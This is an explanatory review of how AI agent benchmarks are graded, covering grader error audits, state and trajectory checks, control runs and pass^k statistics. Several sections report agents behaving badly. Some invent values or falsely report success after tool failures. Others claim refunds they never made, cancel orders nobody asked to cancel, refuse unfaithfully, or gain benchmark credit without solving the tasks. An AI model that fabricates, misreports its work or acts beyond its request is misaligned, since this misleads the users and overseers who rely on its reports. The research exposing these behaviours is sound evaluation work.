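| Total | 718 | 257 | 975 |

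The grader and the annotators agreed in 74% of the reviews. A grader that passed every run would have agreed with the annotators equally often, so the two kinds of error, false passes and false failures, are more informative than the agreement rate.

The annotators agreed with about 95% of the grader's passes but only half of its fails, so its passes are much more reliable than its fails. They judged 74% of the reviewed runs successful, while the grader passed 53%.

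Kamiński and colleagues designed the grader to be strict, but it still passed 26 of the 257 runs that people failed, or about one in ten. Their conclusion that it almost never passes a wrong run is therefore too generous. Their headline agreement figure of 0.76 measures how consistently the annotators judged the grader's verdicts, not how often the grader was right.

The paper doesn't break down the 230 wrongful failures by cause. Some probably occurred because replay blocks valid routes that are missing from the recording. An agent can also fail for sensibly asking the user to clarify a vague request. Other agents may have failed because they skipped an effect that the explorer produced but the user never clearly asked for.

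The annotators also judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference runs' answers fully correct. Kamiński and colleagues infer that grading against these answers would wrongly penalize about one task in five. This is a good reason not to use an agent's unchecked answer as the answer key, but a much weaker argument against answer-based grading in general, because builders can have experts check the stored answers, as MCP-Atlas does. The effect-based grader also made errors, failing 32% of the runs that people passed.

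### Incomplete lists of interchangeable tools

Of the 4,651 effect checkpoints in DynamicMCPBench, 84.5% accept only one tool. Sometimes no other tool would work, but the distiller may also have overlooked one. In an audit of 100 tasks, all 67 listed alternatives were interchangeable with the tool in the reference run. Nobody has measured how many valid alternatives are missing from the lists.

Kamiński and colleagues showed 4,500 failed effect checkpoints to four language models and asked whether the agent had achieved the same effect in another way. The models overturned 4.9 to 5.7% of the failures, so unrecognized alternatives seem to explain only a small part of the grader's strictness. This estimate is rough because the prompt told the models to answer no unless the evidence was clear, and the models didn't review value checkpoints, which make up about half of all unmet checkpoints.

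*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for such lists by ignoring calls that only read data. Its agents work on a simulated phone with 101 tools. The calls that change something must match those in a reference solution, in any order that respects their dependencies. A program compares exact values such as IDs, and a language model compares flexible text such as the wording of a message.

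Froger and colleagues tested this grader on 450 hand-labeled runs. The results can be compared with those for DynamicMCPBench:

| Grader | Share of passed runs that were correct | Share of correct runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaia2 | 99% | 95% |
| Gaia2 runs, graded by a language model alone | 53% | 83% |
| DynamicMCPBench | 95% | 68% |

Gaia2's advantage probably comes partly from its setting, because its builders control the whole simulated phone and there are usually fewer ways to change a record than to find a fact. The approach also wouldn't suit most DynamicMCPBench tasks, where the grader needs to check the reading itself.

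### Combining the trajectory with other records

A trajectory normally shows only what the agent requested and what the tool returned, so it can't expose a tool that, like MedAgentBench's, reports changes it never made. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, therefore keep three separate records of each run. For Mara's refund, they would provide this evidence:

| Record | What it would show |
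|---|---|
| Trajectory | The agent called `refund_order` for O-917, and the tool reported success |
| Server log | The shop's server received a refund request for O-917 |
| Final snapshot | The stored data includes a refund for O-917 |

The harness collects the trajectory and server logs where the agent can't edit them, and adds the grading files only after the agent stops. The 300 tasks have 2,159 grading items in total. Programs check objective conditions, such as whether the agent made a forbidden call, and a language model judges qualities such as clear writing.

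Each run gets three scores from 0 to 1, which combine as follows:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

The safety score multiplies the rest of the score, so good work can't make up for a serious violation. Robustness is the share of tool types that the agent got working again after the harness deliberately made them fail. A run passes if it scores at least 0.75.

Robustness is automatically 1 if the harness causes no failures. It caused none in the runs behind the main results, so every safe run started with 0.2 points and could pass with a completion score of about 0.69.

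Ye and colleagues then tested whether a language model could replace this process. They gave Gemini 3 Flash more than 2,000 runs by five agents and compared its findings with their grader's. Gemini missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader had found (44%) and 15 of the 118 failures to recover from errors (13%).

The judge saw the full conversation, every tool call and even the grader's source code. It lacked only the server logs and the final snapshot. The paper nevertheless presents this as a test of "trajectory-opaque" grading, meaning grading that ignores how the agent reached its result. A grader that sees only the agent's output would presumably miss more than the 44% this judge missed, but Ye and colleagues did not test one.

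The paper offers two explanations for the missed violations. Language models apply exact rules unreliably and sometimes explain away the agent's violations, and some violations are visible only in records that the judge lacked. More checks by programs could address the first problem, and giving the judge more records could address the second, but the paper doesn't separate the effects of the two problems.

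Two people reviewed the disputed cases without knowing which grader had flagged them. They sided with the combined grader on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 recovery cases. The combined grader was fairly clearly more accurate, but the size of the gap is uncertain. With only 27 violations, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 63%. The reviewers also found problems in 2 of 50 runs that both graders had cleared, so some violations are probably missing from the count.

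### Errors in the record itself

Grading from a trajectory depends on an accurate record of who did what. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined the published records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents on shared benchmarks. In 68% of 2,334 records from τ-bench's airline tasks, the list of the agent's actions also contained actions by the grader.

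τ-bench's grader finds the correct final state by replaying the reference solution in the environment that the agent used. The environment adds every action to one list, and the leaderboard saved that list as the agent's work. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list contained the whole reference solution. A checkpoint grader that read these lists would probably pass all 58.

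This error did not change the original scores, which did not depend on the saved lists. But it would affect anyone who regraded the records or used them to train a model. Deleting the end of each list would not remove all of the grader's actions, because they sometimes appear in the middle. Liu recommends labeling every action with its source. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the problem and added a warning, but as of early November 2026 they had not corrected the records.

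### What the agent tells the user

A grader that checks only the tool calls will miss a false report, even if the trajectory is accurate. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studies what models tell users when a tool returns nothing usable. Each of its 1,024 test items asks for an exact value, such as an account balance, that the model can get only from one tool. The model has to call the tool, which always fails.

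Suppose the tool reports success but returns the balance as "#Zx!!". Sethi and colleagues sort the possible responses into four types:

- **Honest report:** the model explains that the account service returned an unreadable value.
- **Unfaithful refusal:** the model claims that it isn't allowed to access balances, although the tool exists for that purpose.
- **Hedged answer:** the model gives "#Zx!!" as the balance but warns that it may be corrupted.
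- **Fabrication:** the model invents a balance of $4,182.30, or gives "#Zx!!" without a warning.

They count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. With a typical business prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses to 14.1% of the 688 items in the main analysis. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| **Reported success** | |
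| A redacted value | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | 23.3% |
| An outdated or expired value | 18.6% |
| Data without the needed field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| **Reported an error** | |
| A server error | 0% |
| A timeout | 0% |

An effect checkpoint can't distinguish the agent that invented the figure $4,182.30 from the one that admitted the problem here. If the checkpoint requires only a successful call with the right account number, both runs pass, because the tool reported success. Adding a value checkpoint for the real balance would make both fail, because no tool result contains that balance.

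The exact rates probably don't apply to current agents, because Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older, smaller model and the tools were simple stand-ins. Another Gemini model labeled the responses, and the researchers checked its labels against one person's on only 30 items. But false reports also occur in longer tasks. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that among agents designed to signal explicitly when they have finished, 75.8% of failures on AppWorld were falsely reported as successes.

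Sethi and colleagues also reduced the problem by telling the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" whenever the tool had returned no usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. A grader could read this line too, but a benchmark that added the instruction would no longer be testing the agent as its developer built it.

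Another solution is to grade the agent's words and actions together. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) does this for voice agents that answer calls about bank cards. Its judge, a language model, receives the conversation, the tool calls and the database rows the tools returned, so it can fail an agent that tells a caller "your card is frozen" without freezing the card.

The combined record also shows leaks that would not appear in the tool calls or the final state. Some agents correctly refused to help callers who failed the identity check but told them which detail was wrong, which would help an impostor on the next attempt.

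## Where the grading methods disagree, and how graders are audited

Every grading method misses something, so two graders can give the same run opposite verdicts. In an invented example, Ben tells a shop that the mug in his order O-342 arrived damaged, requests a refund and asks how much he will get. The mug normally costs $24, but Ben paid $18 after a discount. He also has an order for a lamp, O-350, that hasn't shipped. A correct run of this task refunds $18 for the mug, changes nothing else and tells Ben the right amount.

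### Five runs and six graders

In the reference solution, the agent looks up O-342 with `get_order` and then refunds the mug with `refund_item`. Six graders could check a run as follows:

- **Call matching** requires exactly those two calls, in that order.
- **Answer matching** compares the amount in the final message with $18.
- **Claims** gives the final message to an LLM judge with two claims: the shop has refunded the mug, and the amount is $18. A run passes with a coverage of at least 0.75.
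- **Positive state check** requires an $18 refund for the mug in the database.
- **Full state check** also requires that all other refunds and orders are unchanged.
- **Checkpoints** require a tool result that shows the $18 price and a successful `refund_item` call for the mug.

Their verdicts on five runs are below, with the wrong ones in bold:

| What the agent does | Correct? | Call matching | Answer matching | Claims | Positive state check | Full state check | Checkpoints |
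|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference solution and reports $18 | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Finds the mug with `search_purchases`, refunds it and reports $18 | Yes | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up the order, refunds nothing and reports an $18 refund | No | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refunds the mug, also cancels the lamp and reports $18 | No | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail | **Pass** |
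| Refunds the mug but reports $24 | No | **Pass** | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | **Pass** |

Call matching rejects the search route because the tool has a different name, even though Ben gets the same refund. It passes the agent that reported $24 because it doesn't check the final message. It catches the canceled lamp only because this version forbids extra calls.

Answer matching and claim checking make the same two mistakes here because both grade only the message. They can't distinguish a real refund from a false report of one, and they miss the lamp because the message doesn't mention it. The $24 message fails the claim check because it meets only one of the two claims, but it would have passed if the list had included two more easy claims.

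The positive state check passes because it only verifies that Ben has his $18. Adding the negative assertions catches the canceled lamp but not the error in what the agent told Ben, because the database doesn't record the agent's messages. The checkpoints miss both errors because `get_order` returns the $18 price regardless of what the agent later reports. A builder could catch both by forbidding `cancel_order` and requiring "$18" in the final message, but only if they anticipated the cancellation.

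Requiring a run to pass both the full state check and a check of the reported amount gives the right verdict on all five runs. Either answer matching or claims can be used to check the amount. ThinkingBox uses a similar combination for some of its tasks.

The drawback is that a correct run now has two chances to be wrongly rejected. Combining graders also doesn't fix a fault they share. If the builder had stored the list price of $24 as the correct refund, both graders would reject every correct run.

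### Wrong passes and wrong failures

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can mislead when applied to graders. In most audits a false positive is a bad run that passed, but in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) it is a good result that the grader rejected, because the grader there is meant to detect unmet criteria. "Wrong pass" and "wrong failure" are clearer terms.

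The two errors also have different consequences. A wrong pass inflates a weak agent's score and, if the grader supplies training rewards, can teach a model to repeat the failure. A wrong failure lowers scores and may slow learning, but it doesn't reward bad work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* acknowledges that this argument is based on how graders work and not on a measured effect, but it is a good reason to report the two error rates separately.

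A little algebra shows how they combine. Let *p* be the share of runs that really succeed, *a* the share of correct runs that the grader fails, and *b* the share of incorrect runs that it passes. Then:

score = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 10% of failed runs and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones. An agent that succeeds half the time still scores 50%, because the two kinds of error cancel out, but an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 82%. The real gap of 40 points shrinks to 32, because the errors multiply every difference between agents by 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the two error rates. This assumes that the error rates are the same for both agents. The grader will probably make more wrong failure verdicts on an agent that often finds unusual routes than on one that works the way the builder expected.

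Builders tend to notice grader errors late. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can revive old software, reports that its builders found 28 grader defects while constructing the tests. Of these, 24 caused wrong failures and two caused wrong passes. In all but one case, the builders first blamed the model. One wrong pass came from a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of the test cases, so an agent could fail one of 13 cases and still receive full marks.

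The same project has an easy way to spot stored answers that may be wrong. If several independently written programs agree with one another but not with the stored answer, someone should check that answer. It may still be right, because the programs may share a mistake.

### The July 2026 validity audit

To find out how often verdicts are wrong, someone has to read the runs. In their audit of tool-calling benchmarks, Vaghasiya and colleagues examined one run per task on four benchmarks:

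| Benchmark | Main grading method | Agent's model | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail tasks | Database state and checks on the conversation | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claims in the answer | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Parsed calls and simulated state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | One judgment of the whole run | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

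Three experts reviewed the request, the tool calls and their results, the changes in state and the final response. They decided whether the agent had achieved the user's goal and settled their disagreements through discussion. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each averaged less than four minutes per run, which is quick for a long trajectory. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed at first, or whether they could see the official verdict. The overall error rate of 18.5% is therefore a rough figure. It is also specific to these agents, since another model would make different mistakes and take different routes.

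The paper separates the two kinds of error only for τ²-Bench, which had eight wrong failures and three wrong passes. The official score was therefore about 4.5 points too low.

One wrong failure involves a customer who cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected state. The run failed because the grader searched the answer for "1628", a total that includes flights the customer was canceling. Here the state check was right and the answer check was wrong, because the builder had stored the wrong amount. (The paper files this case under the retail tasks, although it clearly concerns an airline.)

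In one of the wrong passes, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the expected database had no changes and no other check required the return.

In BFCL, the experts blamed many errors on comparisons of the simulated state. Of the 25 official failures in a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, 20 were labeled "state mismatch". Some of these agents had left out a required action. Others produced a state that differed from the stored one only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request, or would have corrected the mistake if the benchmark hadn't ended the run. The paper doesn't count how many of the 20 belong to each group, so readers can't tell how many of those failures were real.

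LiveMCPBench's high error rate may come from the software's default setup. A language model writes a new list of key points each time it grades a task, and uses the human-written steps only if that fails. Two gradings of the same run can therefore apply different criteria. The default judge is also GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the benchmark's paper recommends. This may be why the experts agreed with it only 69% of the time, compared with the 79 to 81% that Mo and colleagues reported.

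Vaghasiya and colleagues offer their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, as a better design. It checks the state with programs first and uses an LLM judge only for qualities such as clear communication. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs, and the other 19 were all runs it wrongly failed. The design is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence of how much it helps, because the tasks and most of the models were different and the researchers were testing their own benchmark.

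A second audit from the same month covers agents that operate websites and desktop programs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models read all of them, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including every run on which the models disagreed. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task and the grader was wrong. In another seven (4.7%), the task was broken. On AssistantBench, for example, an agent looking for a restaurant met a search engine error and then a test meant to block bots.

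Dong and colleagues found grader errors in 5 of 23 failures on WebArena, 8 of 57 on OSWorld and none of 24 on WorkArena, which checks particular records and fields in a business application. With only 24 failures checked, WorkArena's true error rate could still be above 10%. They audited only failures, so they could not have found runs that the graders wrongly passed.

Such reviews need people who know the subject. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, the task writers explained why GPT-6 Astra had failed, and reviewers then compared the explanations with the agent's files. Some of the runs graded as failures contained correct results, so the published pass rate was too low.

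### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Expert audits find faults after publication. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned the common faults into a list of questions that builders can ask beforehand. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist has three parts:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure.
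- **Outcome validity:** the grader passes a run if, and only if, the agent completed the task.
- **Reporting:** the builders publish the known weaknesses, the statistical uncertainty and suitable points of comparison.

Auditors use the checklist to determine whether a state check's stored answer allows every valid final state, whether the grader also checks data the agent should leave alone, and whether the required change is too complex for an agent to make by accident. For LLM judges, they look for evidence of accuracy and consistency.

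Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

The best-known finding is that an agent that returned an empty response passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In those tasks, the correct outcome is to change nothing, for instance because the customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. An agent built on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%. An empty response doesn't show that the agent knows the refund rules, so the task is as much at fault as the grader.

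Errors in other benchmarks raised some scores and lowered others. One WebArena question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. An agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the LLM judge accepted this total of 53 minutes even though the stored answer is 63. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

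Filling in a checklist still requires judgment. The completed form for τ-bench records no vulnerabilities in the benchmark's implementation, although an empty response exposes problems with items a few lines away. Running a do-nothing agent is a more reliable way to find out whether one can pass than asking a reviewer. Yet of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA had published a result for a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

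### Control runs

A control run is one whose correct verdict the builder already knows. The two basic controls are a run of the reference solution, which must pass, and a run that does nothing, which must fail. If the reference solution fails, the task may be impossible or the grader too strict, and if the run that does nothing passes, the grader is too lenient.

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran both controls on every task of a test kit for small coding agents before any agent attempted it. Each task is a fault in a public software project, and the grader runs hidden tests on the agent's fix. The reference fix passed on all 580 tasks. An empty fix passed on one task, which Nguyen removed. Another 73 tasks in the original collection never loaded, so the perfect score applies only to tasks that already worked. In later checks of 481 tasks with the final version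 of the container software, the reference fix passed on every task and the empty fix on none.

These controls establish that the grader can tell a complete solution from no solution. Most failed runs fall somewhere in between. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, therefore added two more kinds of control. For Ben's mug, the four might be:

| Control | What it does | Required verdict |
|---|---|---|
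| Reference | Looks up the order, refunds the mug and reports $18 | Pass |
| No action | Stops at once | Fail |
| Near miss | Follows the reference but refunds the next item in the order | Fail |
| Harmless variant | Looks up the order twice, then follows the reference | Pass |

A program can create all four from the stored calls by dropping a step, changing an argument to a neighboring value, or adding a lookup. Zhang and colleagues did this for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The grader gave the right verdict on every control in 89 tasks. In 33 others, it rejected the run that did nothing but passed at least one near miss. On average, it caught only 53% of the near misses in those 33 tasks.

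In the remaining 24 tasks, all from the airline set, a run that did nothing passed the database check. In 23 of these, no other check applied, so the run got full marks. The fault that the checklist exposed in τ-bench in 2025 was still present in its successor in November 2026. No task's grader rejected a run with a harmless extra lookup, but this is a weak test of whether graders accept other valid routes.

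The same approach works for an LLM judge. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge of MCP-Atlas answers with a known correct verdict on the benchmark's 500 public tasks:

| What the judge received | What it should do | Tasks where it did otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The stored claims, word for word | Accept all of them | 25 |
| A correct paraphrase | Accept | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off, within the stated tolerance of 5% | Accept | 100 |
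| Numbers 6% off | Reject | 40 |
| The same input twice | Give the same verdict | 72 |

The judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks even at the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. It also applied the 5% tolerance unreliably, which suggests that a program should compare the numbers. The effect on pass rates may be smaller than these counts, because a real run can pass with up to a quarter of the credit missing. The paper doesn't state whether that threshold applied here.

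Builders can also check whether their set of controls is complete. Zhang and colleagues deleted one check at a time from the τ²-bench graders and looked for a control whose verdict changed. If the builder deletes the assertion that Ben's other orders are unchanged and all four controls in the table above still get the right verdicts, the set contains no run with an unwanted cancellation, and the builder should add one.

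A person needs to check any unexpected verdict, because the control may be at fault. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the researchers shortened the reference scripts or damaged their output files, and 44 of the 133 results still passed the official tests. When inspected, 34 of these met every requirement, for example because the deleted line had only printed a message. The other ten exposed real gaps in the tests for six tasks. The reference solution also failed on 22 of the 66 tasks in the researchers' setup. They treated this as a fault of their own environment and excluded those tasks.

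Language models can help find faults in grading code, but the faults they report also need testing. One model read the grading code for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional computer tasks, and reported 723 possible defects. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 remained. The researchers could test 70 suspected defects by running an example through the real grader. They confirmed 36 and refuted two. Nearly all the other tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' setup.

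Most of the defects that Zhang and colleagues found were wrong passes, whereas Dong and colleagues and the software revival project found mainly wrong failures. Their methods probably explain much of the difference. Testing a grader on deliberately damaged solutions shows where it is too lenient, while reviewing failed runs shows where it is too strict. Builders also have more reason to investigate a surprising failure than a pass. To estimate both error rates, auditors need to sample passes and failures and have people judge them by the same standard.

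### Reading the logs

Control runs test for faults that someone has already thought of, and reading the logs can reveal others. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The logs were far too long to read by hand, so they used Docent, a program in which a language model searches logs for behavior that the researchers describe, such as ignoring an instruction. They applied it to 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks and checked a sample of its findings themselves.

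Agents behaved very differently in runs that received the same score. For example, some booked flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that scores only success gives such a run zero. It gives the same score when the agent admits that it can't complete the booking, which a company would much prefer.

The logs also showed successes that the agents hadn't earned. On AssistantBench, which asks questions that require web research, agents came across the stored answer online in eight cases, and some gained accuracy by guessing. Zhang and colleagues note that in 2026, auditors obtained high scores on well-known agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

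Other problems made agents look worse than they were. AssistantBench told agents to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information, but the surrounding agent program told them to return an answer with a marker for failure. Some models followed the second instruction and explained why they had no answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer. Across three benchmarks, agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether an agent would have succeeded without the obstacle, since it might have failed at a later step.

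Their most serious discovery was that an agent in τ-bench's official software had been shown actual test tasks from the airline set, among the worked examples it sees before it starts. The researchers learned this from the logs after spending about $1,000 on runs with the agent, and they discarded all the results. A grader could not have caught the problem, because it checks only whether the agent reached the right outcome.

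Log inspection depends on accurate logs, however, and the leaderboard's own τ-bench records later turned out to mix the grader's actions with the agent's.

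## Repeated runs and what a score supports

Even an accurate grade describes only one run. An agent that refunds the right order today might refund the wrong one tomorrow, because language models usually generate text partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to different tool calls. Many benchmark builders therefore run each task several times.

### Estimating pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

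Three measures summarize repeated runs of a task:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single run succeeds.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all *k* runs succeed.

If a task's true success probability is ρ and the runs are independent, these equal ρ, 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ and ρᵏ. Nobody knows ρ, so builders estimate the measures from *n* recorded runs, of which *c* succeeded:

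pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The first formula gives the share of those choices that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes.

Suppose an agent completes Mara's refund in 18 of 20 runs. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four of those runs, 3,060 contain only successes, so pass^4 is about 0.63. Only two runs failed, so any four include a success and pass@4 is 1.

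| *k* | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |

A simpler estimate of pass^4 raises the observed success rate to the fourth power, which gives 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this "plug-in" estimate is too high on average, because it can count the same recorded run more than once.

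An agent can pass every run without being perfectly reliable. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 86% has about a 5% chance of passing 20 out of 20 runs.

### ThinkingBox's 20 runs per task

Li and colleagues ran every model 20 times on each of ThinkingBox's 507 business tasks. Five of the 18 models show how far the measures can diverge:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks always solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Tasks never solved |
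|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Qwen3.8-27B solved nearly nine tasks in ten at least once, but its pass^20 is only about 11%.

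The pass^20 column appears to mix two estimates. Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate, which counts a task solved 19 times as 0.36 of a task, because the unbiased estimate counts any task with fewer than 20 successes as zero. But Claude Opus 5's figure is exactly 241 ÷ 507, the share of tasks it always solved, so it seems to come from the unbiased estimate. With that estimate, GPT-6 Astra would score 45.6%, Kimi-K3 13.4% and Qwen3.8-27B 7.5%. The order of the five models stays the same, but Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-6 Astra is probably larger than the table shows.

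GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but their pass^20 scores are 29 points apart. To see how this can happen, suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. The first always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the second has a 50% chance of solving any task in each run. Over two runs per task, the first agent's pass^2 and pass@2 are both 50%, while the second agent's pass^2 is 25% and its pass@2 is 75%.

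For two runs, the relationship is exact. If μ is the average success probability across tasks and τ² is its variance, then:

pass^2 = μ² + τ²

pass@2 = 2μ − μ² − τ²

More variation between tasks therefore raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 when the average stays the same. GPT-6 Astra is closer to the first agent, since 75% of its tasks had the same outcome in all 20 runs, compared with 20% of Kimi-K3's.

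This is also why builders must calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. If Kimi-K3 had a 57.37% chance of passing each task on any given run, its pass^20 would be about 0.001%.

Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, whose wording also changes between runs. Li and colleagues had two language models check 19,390 of the customer's follow-up messages, and the models flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Two people confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they reviewed. The problem seems fairly small overall, but the flagged rate was 24% in conversations with GPT-5.2, so these errors could affect some models' reliability scores more than others.

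### Which measure suits which use

pass@1 is the natural measure for a company that handles many different requests once each, because it estimates the share that will succeed. pass^k adds information about where the failures occur. If an agent always succeeds at some kinds of request and always fails at others, the company can give it the first kind and leave the rest to people. This is much harder with an agent that fails unpredictably.

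pass@k makes sense when failed attempts do no harm and something can pick out the successful one, such as a set of software tests. It is a poor measure for Mara's refund. A benchmark resets the shop before each run, but if an agent in a real shop refunds O-881 on its first attempt, refunding O-917 on the second doesn't undo the mistake. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on programming for business-management software, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k because success after repeated retries does not match its intended use.

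The number of runs also needs to match the claim. Kamiński and colleagues report that the strongest models on DynamicMCPBench would score 7 to 8 points higher if each run counted separately instead of all three having to succeed.

Comparing the measures can also show what training changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on ThinkingBox-style tasks. The average success rate rose from about 52% to 61%, and pass^k also rose, but the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were not statistically significant. They conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

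### Sampling error and benchmark size

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work an agent might do, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. With one run on each of *M* tasks and a success rate of *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *M*)

A score of 50% on 100 tasks therefore has a margin of about 10 points either way, and on 1,000 tasks about 3. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. For four of the benchmarks, the formula gives:

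| Benchmark | Tasks | Margin at a score of 50% | Margin at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | ±10.1 points | ±6.0 points |
| MCPMark | 127 | ±8.7 points | ±5.2 points |
| ThinkingBox | 507 | ±4.4 points | ±2.6 points |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |

These margins assume that the tasks are independent random draws from the work of interest. But builders choose tasks deliberately, and Li and colleagues state that their tasks are not a representative sample of business work. The margins therefore account for chance variation in which tasks are drawn, but not for bias in how builders select them.

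The number of tasks can also overstate how well a benchmark separates models. In DynamicMCPBench, 31% of the 750 tasks were solved by no model and 2% were solved by every model. These tasks affect the scores but can't affect the ranking.

### Why repeated runs are not new tasks

Running each of 507 tasks 20 times produces 10,140 runs, but the resulting score is less precise than one from 10,140 different tasks. Repeating Mara's refund 20 times gives a good estimate of how often the agent completes that refund, but doesn't show how it handles a hotel booking.

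Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

variance = τ² ÷ *M* + (average of ρ(1 − ρ)) ÷ (*M* × *N*)

The first term comes from differences between tasks, and the second from random variation between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

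In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the average score was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 runs as independent tasks gave 2.5. (A 95% margin is about twice the standard error.)

Li and colleagues report a standard error of 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5's ThinkingBox score. Treating all 10,140 runs as separate tasks would give about 0.5, which is far too small. A single run of each task would have given about 2.1, so the other 19 runs per task barely improved the precision of the average. They are mainly useful for measuring the agent's consistency.

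A common way to get the margin right is to resample whole tasks, known as a cluster bootstrap. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office assistants in simulated workspaces, uses these steps:

1. Calculate the average result for each task across its runs.
2. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many tasks as the original. Some tasks will appear twice or more, and others not at all.
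3. Average the results of the tasks in the new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

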